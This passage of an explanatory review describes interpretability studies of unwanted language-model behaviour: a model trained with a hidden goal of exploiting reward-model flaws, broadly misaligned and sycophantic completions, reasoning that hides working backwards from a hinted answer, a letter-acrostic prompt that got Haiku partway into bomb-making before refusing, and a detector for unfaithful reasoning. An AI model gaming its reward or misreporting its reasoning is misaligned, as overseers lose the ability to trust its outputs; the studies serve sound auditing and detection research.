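The interventions are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph predicts the effect of every feature on every later one, but these experiments test only a few of those predictions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing wrong with a model using this method would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

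### Explaining unwanted behaviour

In one case, Haiku refused a request too late. The prompt asked it to join the first letters of several words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku began to comply and refused only in its next sentence. The graphs suggested that it had not connected the word with the request to make one. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at that word could produce an immediate refusal. In a convincing control, activating other features that respond to "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most across a range of strengths.

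Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these flaws was active on all 100 short texts formatted as conversations with an assistant, but on only one of the 100 texts without this formatting.

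Suppressing such features cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, it cut the share of completions with irrelevant advice to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%. The model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, but this came mostly from other features, apparently because training had taught it that habit directly. The case shows that a graph can distinguish different causes of similar behaviour. The search was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the hidden goal.

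Researchers at OpenAI compare two completions of the same prompt instead of tracing a whole graph. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe how they sampled one completion with the unwanted behaviour and one without it, and scored sparse-autoencoder features by how much they favoured the unwanted one. The score of a feature with direction d at one token of the prompt is

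δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the feature's activity at that token, ā is its average activity over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the completion's loss. The loss is lower when the completion is more probable, so a positive δ means that replacing the feature's activity with its average should make the completion less probable.

For example, suppose the activity along d is 4 above average. If the gradient along d is −0.3 for the unwanted completion and −0.05 for the acceptable one, the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, and the difference is 1.0. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activity is the same and only the gradients differ. The researchers averaged these differences over tokens and pairs of completions, then kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

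The first study applied the method to 35 pairs of completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Many of the top features promoted tokens such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". A second study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

To test the features, Dupre la Tour and Mossing suppressed them one at a time in the misbehaving model and activated them in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the completions. Many features reduced or increased the unwanted behaviour, and the researchers compared these effects with the typical range for random features. They also tested the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. Fewer of those changed the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller, which suggests that attribution adds something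 to a simple comparison of activity.

In both studies, activating the same feature increased the unwanted behaviour more than activating any other feature the researchers tested. Misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers called the feature "provocative" because it promotes words such as "screaming" and "unacceptable", responds most to long and emotionally charged political arguments, and produces violent or extreme language when they steer with it. The steering results show that the feature can cause both behaviours. To show that either misbehaving model relies on it, we would also need to measure the effect of suppressing it.

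### Reasoning text that does not match the computation

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but the prompt included an answer of 4 that a person had supposedly worked out by hand. The graph suggested that Haiku had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

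Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved the output away from 0.8. Changing the suggested answer also changed the written reasoning, which then ended at the new suggestion. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, Haiku calculated it correctly whatever the prompt suggested. This control shows that a hint alone doesn't make Haiku work backwards. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the hint in the harder problem.

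Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their detector works in four steps:

1. In each sentence, it selects tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the meaning and what followed.
2. It traces an attribution graph for the selected tokens, and a small neural network turns each sentence's graph into a list of numbers.
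3. It averages the model's activity at layer 15 over each sentence and converts this into a second list, which stands for the written reasoning.
4. It links the sentences in each set by order and similarity, matches the two sets, and adds up the differences between matched sentences and between their links.

A large total suggests unfaithful reasoning. Training adjusts the networks so that examples labelled faithful get small totals and those labelled unfaithful get totals above a margin. With a margin of 1, a total of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3 for a faithful example and 0.7 for an unfaithful one.

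The table compares the detector with a language model that judges the text and with an earlier method based on attribution graphs. F1 combines the share of unfaithful cases that a method finds and the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Questions | New detector, accuracy | Judge, accuracy | Earlier graph method, accuracy | New detector, F1 | Judge, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
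| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% | Out of memory | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Biomedicine | 78.0% | 70.2% | Out of memory | 79.7% | 69.2% |

Another table in the paper swaps the results for algebra and biomedicine, so it's unclear which results belong to which subject. The detector has the highest accuracy on all four sets, but its advantage in F1 is sometimes small. Removing the network that reads the attribution graphs lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points, so the graphs seem to help. Detectors transferred fairly well between some subjects but mostly poorly to or from algebra.

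These figures measure agreement with human annotators, who labelled the reasoning by its observable signs. Nobody had an independent record of how the model reached its answers. The comparison is also less direct than the paper's title suggests, because the numbers representing the written text come from the model's hidden activity. Shen and colleagues don't intervene on the features in their graphs. The detector may therefore be useful for flagging suspicious reasoning, but a flag doesn't establish that the model computed its answer in some other way.

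### How strong the checks are

The table sorts the main cases by the checks behind them. A dash means that the papers discussed here report no such check.

| Case | Intervention on features | Control or comparison | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step recall | Suppression and swaps | Matched features, in Gemma | Found in Gemma and Llama |
| Rhyme planning | Suppression and activation | Same features at other positions | Not found in Gemma on the same prompt |
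| Addition | Suppression and replacement | Effects on the other path | Similar methods in earlier studies |
| Late refusal | Activation | Other "bomb" features | – |
| Working back from a hint | Suppression | A problem the model can solve | – |
| OpenAI's misaligned completions | Suppression and activation | Random features and those chosen by activity | – |
| Hidden goal | Suppression | – | – |
| Unfaithful-reasoning detector | – | Human labels and other detectors | – |

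Two-step recall has the strongest support because it passed both kinds of test, though mostly on simple factual questions. The control at other positions makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have changed Haiku's rhyme, but it does not test other models. The replication in Gemma did not find the same plan, which limits how far the claim generalises but does not weaken the evidence that Haiku planned that couplet.
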